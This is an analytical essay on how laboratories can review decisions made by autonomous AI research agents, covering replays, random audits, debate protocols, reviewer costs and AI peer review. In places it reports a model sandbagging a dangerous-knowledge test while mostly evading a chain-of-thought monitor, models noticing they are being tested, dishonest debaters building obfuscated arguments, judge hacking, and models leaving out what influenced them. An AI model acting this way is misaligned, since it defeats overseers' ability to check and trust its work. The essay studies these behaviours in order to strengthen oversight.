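Some philosophers would say that the reviewer doesn't need the agent's true reasons. They argue that people who demand transparency from AI mostly want to know whether its decisions are correct. How an algorithm reached a decision is a poor guide to this, they say, because algorithms often rely on proxies, features that merely tend to go along with whatever makes a decision right.

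In one of their examples, an AI recommends comfort care over chemotherapy for a man with advanced cancer, partly because of his ethnic group. His doctor disagrees, and hearing about the role of ethnicity would probably make her trust the advice even less. But the man comes from a culture in which sharing food is central, and chemotherapy would take away his enjoyment of eating, which he values more than extra time. Learning this would show the doctor what she overlooked, and she could check it with her patient. It is a good reason for comfort care even if the AI never considered it.

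The philosophers think a story made up afterwards can still be useful, though a critic might object that only the AI's track record counts. They argue that even an AI that is right 99% of the time is sometimes wrong, and a specific argument can reveal that this is one of those times. They accept that people may fall for a plausible but false argument, but they think a case for a wrong decision has to contain a mistake somewhere, and an expert has some chance of finding it.

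This is largely convincing for result 7. The claim is that one data mixture is better than another, and the agent's motives for comparing them don't affect whether that's true. The reviewer's reruns are better evidence than any confession from the agent. The same goes for the textbooks if three fair runs show that they made the model worse.

But in research the mistake may be an omission. Suppose the textbooks make no difference, and the agent has tested them in ten settings with three runs in each. In any one setting, there is a 1 in 8 chance that the models with textbooks do worse all three times. There is about a 74% chance that this happens in at least one setting. If it does, an agent that has to justify its choice in week six can search the log, find those three runs and describe them accurately. The reviewer needs the frozen record to see the other 27 runs.

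The philosophers discuss a related problem, in which a bank's algorithm rejects a black applicant because his credit score is below 720, but rejects white applicants only below 660. Either cut-off would be reasonable, so each rejection looks fine on its own. They propose comparing the justifications across many cases, which doesn't require looking inside the algorithm. A reviewer can compare an agent's justifications in the same way. The agent might have stopped mixture A's runs because the scores had levelled off, but let mixture B's continue because late improvements are common. Both reasons are reasonable, but together they favour mixture B, and she will notice only if she reads them side by side.

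### When the true reason matters

The argument for justification assumes that a person will accept or reject each recommendation. That assumption fits the decision point well but not the weeks before it, when the agent acts on its own choices and nobody reviews most of them. If the laboratory also wants to let the agent choose the data for its next project, it needs to predict what the agent will do, and a sound defence of the last choice may not help it do so.

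If the agent dropped the textbooks because the scans were full of errors, it will probably keep cleanly scanned books next time, but if it dropped them because the files were slow to load, it may throw out any large collection, however valuable. The three runs justify the choice equally well in both cases.

A laboratory that suspects an agent of doing poor work on purpose also needs the true reason, but the agent's chain of thought may not reveal it. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for Sol.

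A laboratory can test a stated reason without relying on the agent's honesty. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent, suggests changing the factor a model cited as decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. With a full record, the laboratory could restore the agent's situation in week two and rerun the choice many times. Suppose the agent drops the textbooks in 18 of 20 replays and cites the poor scans. With clean scans it still drops them in 17 of 20, but when the files load quickly it drops them in only 4. The laboratory then has good evidence that loading time, rather than scan quality, drove the choice.

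In one respect, an AI can be easier to account for than a person, because nobody can replay a human researcher's decisions like this. The laboratory must have kept the same version of the model and all the information the model had at the time. The agent must also behave in the replay as it did originally, which it may not do if it recognizes the replay as a test. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, found that the model mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at another. Replays are a good way to learn the habits of an honest agent, but they give much less assurance about one that is trying to mislead the laboratory.

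## How far back must checking go?

The reviewer who traced result 7 went back as far as the grader and the rule for stopping runs early. She could have gone further, because the agent might have chosen that rule after looking at older runs. Those runs depended on the data-loading code, which the agent had tested on files it picked itself. Each step depends on earlier ones, and nothing in the log indicates where to stop checking.

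Philosophers call this the regress of justification. If every claim needs a reason, and every reason is another claim, the chain of reasons must go on forever, circle back to a claim it was supposed to support, or end at something with no reason behind it. Nobody can check an endless chain, and a circular one provides no independent support. Circularity was the worry when Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to repair the code for evaluating that same model. The reviewer therefore needs a rule for stopping where an error is unlikely to ruin the decision. She could ignore choices that wouldn't change the decision, rely on later checks, examine choices at random, or let a critic decide which ones to examine.

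### Choices that don't change the decision

If mixture B wins by about the same margin at every sensible batch size, it doesn't matter why the agent picked the batch size it used. The reviewer can leave the reasons for a choice unexamined when all the reasonable alternatives lead to the same decision, but somebody has to list those alternatives and try them.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) measured how much single choices can matter. They started with a pilot study of 150 agents running on two Claude models. Each agent worked alone, using the same ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund to test six hypotheses about the market, such as whether trading volume had changed. The design followed an earlier study in which 164 human teams did similar work.

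Whether the agents measured trading volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation in their estimates of its growth. Agents that used dollars typically found that volume had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had shrunk by 4.6%. Estimates were nearly identical among agents that made the same choice. Neither group had made a mistake, because dollar volume can rise while fewer shares change hands if the price goes up. A single choice also explained 88% of the variation for one measure of trading costs. But for three of the other four hypotheses, the most influential choice explained no more than 21%, so a reviewer can't count on finding one choice that explains most of the variation.

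Two AI reviewers then criticised each report, and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, the spread of estimates hardly changed for any hypothesis. The agents next read the five reports with the highest ratings. This reduced the spread by 80–99% among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, but the agents seem to have been copying. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is therefore a poor reason to stop checking.

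### Running the alternatives on ten published papers

Most of the 150 agents rediscovered the same few choices. Gao and Xiao therefore built a system that lists the choices directly, and applied it to ten papers from a leading management journal. For each paper, one agent reproduced the published result from the original data and code. A second agent listed between 138 and 266 options for changing the analysis. A third removed the invalid options and set the test of statistical significance before the system produced any new estimates. The system then ran combinations of options for the four to eight choices that looked most important, which gave 1,755 estimates in all.

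Most of the published conclusions kept their direction, but many lost their statistical significance. In a paper on the effects of a policy change, all 216 estimates were positive, though the typical effect was about half the published one. In another, 95% of the estimates pointed in the published direction but only 3% were significant. That paper studied something that affected whole areas at once, but its authors calculated the uncertainty as though it affected smaller units separately. An AI agent would make a similar mistake if it wrote 1,000 test questions from 20 templates and treated each question as independent evidence.

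The published papers mostly didn't discuss the choices that mattered most. Five of the ten explicitly reassured readers about a choice, but their own data didn't support the reassurance. One, for example, reported that its results were similar without certain groups, but excluding those groups reduced the effect to roughly zero. When a paper identified and explained an important choice, the choice often held up. The sample is small, but it suggests that the reviewer should look hardest at choices the agent's memo doesn't mention.

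The ten assessments cost $553 in model use, with a median of $56 and about three hours of agent time per paper. The cost was this low because testing each alternative only required rerunning a statistical analysis on existing data. The reviewer of the invented memo could test a different grader just as easily by re-marking saved answers, but she would have to train another model to test a different data mixture.

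The ten papers weren't a random sample, so they don't show how often published research is fragile. A result can also lose significance just because the study was small. The assessment also depends on which model does it. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements were about how to test significance. The fourth shows that leaving out an alternative can make a decision look safer than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed correcting for a trend that existed before the change under study, and 46% of its estimates supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% in the original assessment.

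Some choices change a decision only in combination. Mixture B's lead fell from three points to one when the reviewer corrected for both the stopping rule and the grader. Suppose either correction alone would have left a lead of two points, and the laboratory needs 1.5 points to justify the large run. If the reviewer tested the two choices separately, she would pass both and approve a run she should have refused. Gao and Xiao reduce this risk by running combinations, but only of the few choices they vary.

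### Mistakes that a later check would catch

The reviewer can also skip checking a choice if a later check would expose a mistake in it. If there is a 10% chance that the agent mislabelled some data, and a later check would catch this nine times out of ten, the chance that the mistake reaches the decision is 1%. Aviation engineers use similar reasoning when they skip qualifying a tool because somebody verifies its output.

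The system that assessed the ten papers had a check of this kind. One agent reviewed code that another had written, and the work couldn't continue until the agent that wrote it had dealt with every serious problem. The reviews found five errors bad enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. One agent had used an invalid procedure and labelled it a randomisation test. This error and a second substantive one would have produced plausible numbers, but the AI reviewers caught both before people looked at the code. These counts include only the errors that somebody found, so a laboratory can't use them to work out whether a similar review would catch 90% of errors or 50%.

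AI reviewers helped much less in the pilot study, where they had to suggest better methods instead of finding bugs. Many of the agents' original methods were already defensible, so changing them as a reviewer recommended would not necessarily make the answer more accurate. A laboratory can reasonably leave some coding mistakes to a later review, but it shouldn't expect that review to settle judgement calls.

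Some checks can expose a problem even if nobody knows which choice caused it. In one of the ten papers, 91 of the 192 estimates supported the published conclusion, so the result looked fairly solid. Gao and Xiao also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect before the supposed cause has happened. In 90 of the 91 supportive analyses, the test found such an effect, so something other than the supposed cause was probably producing the result. Varying the choices hadn't revealed this because nearly all of them shared the problem.

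The reviewer of the invented memo could test the grader in a similar way, by padding each of 100 answers with a few irrelevant sentences and having the grader mark both versions. If the padded answers score higher, the grader is biased, regardless of how the agent built it.

A later check is a good reason to stop checking further back only if it doesn't use the component in doubt and happens before the laboratory commits itself.

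### Opening choices at random

Tax authorities audit some returns at random, and a reviewer could do the same with an agent's choices. If a share *p* of the choices is flawed, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one flaw, she needs

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*).

If 5% of the choices are flawed, *n* is 58.4, so she has to open 59. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of choices. If exactly 20 of the agent's 400 choices are flawed, opening about 55 is enough.

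It also assumes that she recognises every flaw she sees. The AI auditor in the study by Luo and colleagues missed about 22% of flawed projects even when it had the logs and code. If the reviewer missed flaws at the same rate, she would have to open 76 choices.

She can learn a lot from 59 checks about how careful the agent generally was, but very little about any particular choice. If just one of the 400 choices has a flaw that would ruin the decision, she has about a 15% chance (59 in 400) of checking that choice. She would have to check 380 to raise the chance to 95%. Random checks therefore work well only when the decision would still be sound despite a few mistakes.

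Another advantage of random samples is that the agent can't predict them. If the reviewer always starts from the results in the memo, training could produce an agent that is careful only with the work behind those results. A random sample also reaches abandoned experiments that no cited result would lead her to.

### Letting a critic choose

A second AI could read the whole log and tell the reviewer where to look. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a more demanding version, in which two AI systems take turns making short statements to a human judge. Each tries to convince the judge that it has given the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

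In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob answers that Bali is better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob says an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or average temperatures. If Bob had a stronger objection to Alaska, he would have used it, so one line of argument between strong opponents is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue.

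Debate can settle a very large calculation by repeatedly halving the part in dispute. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous limit. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, picks that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. For a chain of 400 steps in an agent's work, nine rounds of halving would be enough.

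For result 7, the critic might claim that the grader rewards length. The agent replies that mixture B's answers are longer because they show more working. The critic then produces two answers that show the same working but received different marks from the grader, one padded with repetition. The reviewer only has to compare those two answers, but she needs a frozen log to be sure they are genuine. Irving and colleagues note that people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed.

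### Flaws that nobody can find

A critic can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that this happened when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The paper calls these *obfuscated arguments*.

Their example is RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits. A quick mathematical test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number. A judge might suspect this argument, but the physics arguments looked much more like honest ones. When the judge checked a random step, it was right in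 an honest argument and almost always right in a dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw when the argument is wrong. The argument has to be either small enough to search or robust enough that it can't be wrong unless many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

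They also thought that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they can't prove to a layperson step by step. Experts rely on concepts and instincts from experience, and an explicit argument may have to take a completely different route. An outcome-trained researcher would often be in this position. Even if it were honest, it might be right about mixture B and give the reviewer a long argument, built for her benefit, in which neither of them can reliably find the mistakes.

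### Rejecting fragile arguments

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of debate so that the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one where she thinks Bob is wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn. A human judges the last claim. If Alice has hidden an error that neither of them can locate, Bob can lower all his probabilities a little. Alice can't reliably show that any one estimate is wrong, so on average she loses.

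Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice. The protocol therefore guarantees her a win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about the whole. Formally, an argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the probability that these errors change the conclusion is at most *ρ* × *ε*, even if the errors are correlated.

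The memo's recommendation needs all 12 results, so it is as fragile as a 12-part argument can be. Its *ρ* is 12, and the risk to the whole can be 12 times the risk to each part. If any one of three tests were enough to justify using mixture B, *ρ* would be 1. To win this kind of debate, the agent would need several results that support the same point, not just a longer chain of reasoning.

The protocol rejects some correct arguments because they are too delicate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. They suggest that a proof-checking program could check delicate arguments such as mathematical proofs instead. Their guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so the verdict on one $50 million run could still be wrong. It also assumes that an honest Alice can correctly answer every smaller question she divides the problem into.

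*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes simpler rules with a guarantee for each individual question. Its example is an AI agent that does social science research and makes many choices nobody specified. Alice again divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob then either wins the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks one of the smaller claims at random to examine.

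Suppose Alice argues that a statistical assumption is sound because most published papers support it. If she says two-thirds of them do, but most actually don't, then at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supportive don't support it. Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by checking one of her supporting papers at random, and about a 96% chance by checking 11. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one bad paper could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, but he can object that her argument is too fragile.

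The advantage grows when each smaller claim has a similar argument behind it. With three levels, Bob's chance of following a false claim all the way down is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 attempts give him a 95% chance of success, even though there could be nearly a million claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers yes or no. These are mathematical results, and neither protocol includes the disagreements about wording and relevance that a real review would have.

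### Does debate help in practice?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues its case to the judge. It reports that a critic improved the judge's decisions on coding and logic tasks for three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked far fewer claims once a critic had spoken. A laboratory could test for both problems before relying on an AI critic.

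How well debate works also depends on who judges it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes 200 debates in which one AI defended a true statement and another defended a false one. The debates led people to correct their judgements, but not weaker AI models. This is discouraging for a laboratory that wants to save its reviewers' time by having a cheap, weaker model judge the debates.

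Training might improve the debaters or teach them to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate can reduce cheating when models learn from other AI models' feedback, but it cites a 2026 research update that found "judge hacking" alongside more accurate proposals. None of these experiments tested whether a critic can find the one choice that matters in six weeks of an agent's research.

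### Matching the rule to the groundwork

Groundwork that serves as evidence is the easiest to handle. For result 7, the reviewer can vary the choices it depends on and stop when no reasonable alternative would change the decision. If there are too many combinations to try, a critic can suggest which to try first.

She can replace a shared instrument such as the grader, or check a random sample of its work. If 5% of the thousands of marks it has given are wrong, checking 59 at random gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Random checks are much more useful here than among the 400 choices, where she would have to happen to open the right one.

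The agent chose what to pursue based on one-hour optimiser trials, and a reviewer won't find those trials by varying the choices behind the 12 results. A critic with the full log could name a rejected optimiser and ask for a longer run, much as Bob responds to the suggestion of Alaska by proposing Bali.

A critic or a separate agent could propose an option that the first agent never considered, but it might overlook that option too. In the human study that inspired the pilot, 58% of the teams used a method based on relative changes. None of the 150 Claude agents did, though their instructions may have steered them toward a different method. Gao and Xiao recommend combining suggestions from several models to reduce such gaps. Even with all these rules in place, an option that every model overlooks would go unnoticed, as would a mistake that the reviewer examines and takes for a sensible choice.

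## What does tracing back cost?

Following up a critic's suggestions, replacing a grader and rerunning comparisons all take time, and a laboratory may adopt the decision-only rule mainly to save it. Suppose the reviewer of the invented memo needs one hour to check each cited result, half an hour for each earlier choice and eight hours for each shared instrument. These figures are also invented.

| Policy | What she checks | Hours |
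|---|---|---|
| Justify at the decision only | 12 results | 12 |
| Trace back what the decision uses | 12 results, 60 choices, 4 instruments | 12 + 30 + 32 = 74 |
| Trace back and add a random sample | The same, plus 30 of the other 340 choices | 74 + 15 = 89 |
| Explain everything | 12 results, 400 choices, 4 instruments | 12 + 200 + 32 = 244 |

At 40 hours a week, checking an explanation of everything would take one person about six weeks, as long as the agent's whole project. Tracing back would take just under two weeks, and reviewing only the memo would take a day and a half.

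The four instruments take 32 of the 74 hours, more than the 60 choices take. Skipping them to save time would be a mistake, because one bad grader can spoil many results. The laboratory can often reuse them in its next project. If it hasn't changed them, tracing back the next memo would take only 42 hours.

### What would change the order

Each policy in the table includes all the checks in the one above it, so the order can't change as long as a choice takes equally long to check under every policy. But a choice might be quicker to check if the agent wrote down its reason at the time. If the reviewer needed 4.5 minutes per choice with such notes, explaining everything would take as long as tracing back without them. At four minutes per choice, it would take slightly less time, 71 hours.

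But once the agent has written 400 notes, the reviewer can read only the 60 she needs and finish in 48 hours. So the case against making the agent write them all depends on how writing them affects its research.

Poor records make tracing slower. If the reviewer has to reconstruct each old choice from incomplete records, and this takes 3 hours and 20 minutes instead of half an hour, tracing 60 choices takes 200 hours, as long as checking all 400 would take with good records. The two statisticians who investigated the Duke trials spent more than 1,500 hours because they had to do this kind of reconstruction.

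If the agent makes 4,000 choices, explaining everything takes 2,044 hours, about a year's work for one person. Tracing back still takes 74 hours if the decision depends on only 60 of those choices. But when an agent makes more choices, each result will probably depend on more of them, and if the decision depends on 600, tracing back takes 344 hours. The laboratory could limit this by having the agent repeat its most important comparisons with a simple, fixed plan before citing them.

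The random sample of 30 still takes 15 hours and reveals general carelessness about as well as before. But it now covers less than 1% of the other choices instead of 9%, so it is much less likely to include a single disastrous one.

### Labour and delay

At an invented rate of $150 an hour, the 62 hours that tracing adds to reading the memo cost $9,300 in labour. That is worth paying if it prevents one wasted $50 million run in about 5,000 decisions.

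Delay can cost much more. If each working day of delay costs the laboratory $100,000, one reviewer's extra 62 hours cost about $775,000. Tracing back then has to reduce the chance of a wasted run by about 1.6 percentage points to pay for itself. That still seems achievable for a memo with a 31% chance of containing at least one wrong result. Four reviewers working in parallel would cut the delay to two days.

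Academic journals have measured both the work and the delay. The American Journal of Political Science has an outside team rerun the analysis in each quantitative paper before finally accepting it. Inside Higher Ed's *Should Journals Be Responsible for Reproducibility?* reports that, up to May 2017, this took an average of 8 hours of work per paper but added a median of 53 days to publication. Much of that time was spent by authors correcting their files, which they did an average of 1.7 times. An agent could make the same corrections in minutes.

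The journal's checks found few major flaws. Most problems were missing files, thin documentation or small inconsistencies. Economics journals do such checks on a larger scale. *Impacts of AEA data editing*, by the American Economic Association's Data Editor, counts 4,470 reports on 2,791 manuscripts, or about 1.6 per manuscript. Rerunning code can therefore be routine, but it mainly shows that the code produces the published numbers, not that the researchers made good choices.

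Checking the choices takes longer. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur (2026) describes teams that reran published studies and also tried different samples, control variables and methods. They worked on each study for 13 days on average. About 8% of teams took more than 100 days, typically because they found major coding errors or other problems and had to go back and forth with the original authors. Half an hour per choice could be a fair average for the invented project, but any one review could take much longer. If a single choice took 100 hours to sort out, the reviewer's 74 hours would become about 174.

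### When reviewers can't keep up

A laboratory might promise 74 hours of review without having enough people to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with a similar shortage. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by counting *pull requests*, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product.

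The study covered 802 developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

People reviewed more pull requests in total, but the company kept up mainly by shifting review to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% after it. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

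Careful review also became slower. The slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment used to take at least 63 hours from the first saved change to completion. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

Supporters of the decision-only rule could find this encouraging, because the company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues, but their measures could miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its increase in output was probably larger than most companies could expect.

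The result is less reassuring for research. A bad change to a product may crash it or annoy customers, and somebody then undoes the change, but nothing crashes when an agent picks a poor set of test questions. The silent approvals also suggest that a laboratory could require its staff to trace every decision back and find that they were only clicking "approve". *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that growing volume can tire reviewers and lead them to skim or skip reviews. It also quotes the company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid people to review the code.

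### What early records cost and save

The closest human equivalent to explaining choices in advance is *preregistration*, in which researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. In *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) asked 299 researchers, mostly psychologists, how preregistration had affected their work. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, the respondents rated its effect on project length at 3.07, meaning projects took longer. They reported slightly more stress but much better analysis plans (6.01), and 88% would recommend the practice.

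These are the impressions of people who had chosen to preregister. *Preregistration in practice* compared preregistered psychology studies with others and found that the preregistered ones didn't take longer to publish. Both findings can be true, because planning may lengthen a project without delaying publication. The paper also found no robust evidence that preregistration prevents p-hacking, so a written plan may not be enough to stop researchers from picking the analysis that gives the best result.

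Logging takes an agent much less work than preregistration does, because the agent doesn't have to think of a reason for anything. The laboratory pays for storage and some initial engineering.

Getting the same information later can be impossible. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study that requested the data and code for 204 *Science* papers from their authors and could reproduce only 26% of the results. Logs can also replace expensive reruns. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an AI agent that audited papers for the MLSys conference and checked some of them by reading the authors' training logs instead of repeating the full training. In the invented project, reading the logs of one medium-sized run instead of repeating it would save $50,000.

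Checking shared instruments early can also save work. Suppose the data loader has a bug and each of the 12 results takes ten hours to redo. If the reviewer finds the bug in week six, the laboratory must spend 120 hours redoing the results. The tracing policy already requires her to spend eight hours checking the loader, so doing it in week one adds no work unless the agent later changes or abandons the loader.

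### Ideas that are hard to defend

Asking for reasons takes time, but it may do more harm by making decisions worse. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, searched through possible sequences of moves and used a neural network to judge how promising a position looked. People could follow the sequences, but the network's judgement came from a huge number of earlier games, and nobody could turn it into an argument. If AlphaGo had been restricted to moves it could justify by showing a sequence, it would probably have played worse.

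Experienced researchers rely on a similar kind of judgement, often called *research taste*, to sense which experiments will be informative. They develop it by doing many experiments in their own field, and an outcome-trained AI researcher could acquire it in the same way. Some people therefore worry that a strong demand for reasons would make good researchers worse. Researchers might choose ideas that are easy to defend over ideas that are more likely to work, or invent an argument for a sound hunch and then abandon the hunch when somebody refutes the argument.

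The loss could be large. Suppose an agent's well-argued ideas succeed 10% of the time and its unexplained hunches 20% of the time. If it tries 100 ideas that it can defend instead of 100 hunches, it will have about 10 successes instead of 20. When each attempt costs a few dollars, preventing bad attempts saves little. This is a reason to let the agent try things freely, but it still has to test what it finds, because a 20% success rate doesn't justify spending $50 million on an untested hunch.

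All this is conjecture about AI researchers, and the nearest evidence is mixed. The agents in Anthropic's August study still beat the human researchers even though they had to write up each method in advance. But the need to write a respectable paper may be one reason nearly all their methods against flattery were so alike. A laboratory could test whether explaining each idea in advance affects results by requiring it of half its agents and comparing the two groups on hidden tests.

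The AI might also learn to supply reasons on demand. If reviewers' approval of explanations becomes part of an agent's training, the training will reinforce whatever reviewers find convincing. "The scans were poor" sounds better than "the files were slow to load", even when the second is true. In the experiments with planted hints, models often left out what influenced them. Whether asking for more explanations makes this worse wasn't tested, though it's a reasonable prediction.

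Tracing back should do less damage than explaining everything, because the reviewer asks only after the agent has finished exploring. An agent that expects her questions might still stick to choices it can easily defend. She can make this less likely by accepting "it was a hunch" as an answer to why the agent tried something, while insisting on evidence that it worked. She can also use the log to check how good the agent's hunches are. If the laboratory retests 40 options that the agent dropped without a stated reason and finds that 36 of them were worse, she learns more from that than from a reason composed afterwards.

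### How much AI reviewers could save

AI can speed up human reviewers without replacing them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing court cases in which the person being sued hadn't responded. The assistant cut their review time by 24% to 34% and made them more accurate. The same saving would reduce the 74 hours to between 49 and 56. But the court reviewers checked fairly definite requirements, such as the debtor's address, and judging an experiment is harder.

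Replacing the human reviewer with AI looks far cheaper, but somebody still has to decide which of the AI's comments are right. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors for about $0.30 per paper. It also made 512 comments, about 51 per paper.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. This took 469 hours, or 9.5 minutes per criticism. At that rate, a person would need about eight hours to go through a 30-cent review with 51 comments.

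Much of that work may be worthwhile. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that researchers confirmed 83% of the mistakes an AI checker flagged in published AI papers. The checker found only 60% of the mistakes the researchers planted.

Using several AI reviewers helps, but only so much, because they tend to miss the same errors. All the systems in Litvak's test together found 93 of the 100 errors. If the 11 systems in the published results had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have found all 100. The seven errors that every system missed were all things Litvak had deleted from the paper, including a statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every exclusion. The agent's memo omits the one-hour optimiser trials in much the same way.

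Kim and colleagues also found that two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were points that no human reviewer had raised, and the best AI reviewer scored higher overall than the top-rated human on each paper. An AI reviewer is therefore a valuable addition to a human one, but a second AI reviewer adds less variety than a second person would.

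### Reruns by AI

An AI that reruns an analysis can find mistakes that it would miss by reading. This is already practical when reruns are cheap, as in Gao and Xiao's assessments, which cost a median of $56 per paper. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an agent repeated calculations from 111 computational physics papers and came within 5% of the published value for 76% of the 571 claims it checked.

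Machine-learning research is harder to repeat. *RECLAIM* (2026) reports that three agents reproduced between 10% and 27% of 100 machine-learning papers. The most successful of the three reproduced 41% of the papers labelled "run" but only 12% of those labelled "reimplement". If "reimplement" means that the agent had to rebuild the work without the original code, as the label suggests, the gap is another reason for a laboratory to save its agents' code.

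An inexpensive check is of little use if its verdict is wrong. *PaperRepro* (2026) lists earlier agents that cost $1.20 to $2.03 per paper to rate the reproducibility of social science papers on a four-point scale. Their ratings were correct 11% to 21% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. AI checkers can also raise false alarms about sound work. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing* describes a case where the organisers of a reproduction project withdrew their claim that a paper was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

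In the invented project, an AI reviewer could read all 400 choices and flag the suspicious ones for a person. If it flagged 40, checking them would take 20 hours, and the whole review would take 64 hours instead of 74. The AI would save human time as long as it flagged fewer than 60. The AI reviewer would also cover the optimiser trials, which tracing back from the memo would miss.

The saving is less attractive if the AI reviewer shares the research agent's blind spots. Suppose ten of the 400 choices have serious flaws. A reviewer that catches 71% of them will miss about three. If it shares the agent's blind spots on five of the ten, it will miss six or seven, and its report won't show the difference. A person who then checks 30 of the choices it passed has a less than even chance of finding any of the missed flaws.

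The laboratory can have a different model review the log and, as Litvak did with the papers, plant known errors to measure how much the model misses. Its human reviewers can then concentrate on the areas where AI is weakest. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the lead agent caught many of its own mistakes, while the human often noticed problems that required scientific judgement or a look at the experiment's output. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, agents that reviewed student projects were similarly reliable on technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. A person with only ten hours for the invented memo might do best to leave the arithmetic to the AI and ask which optimisers the agent rejected, which data failed to load, and why a small model's results should hold for a large one.
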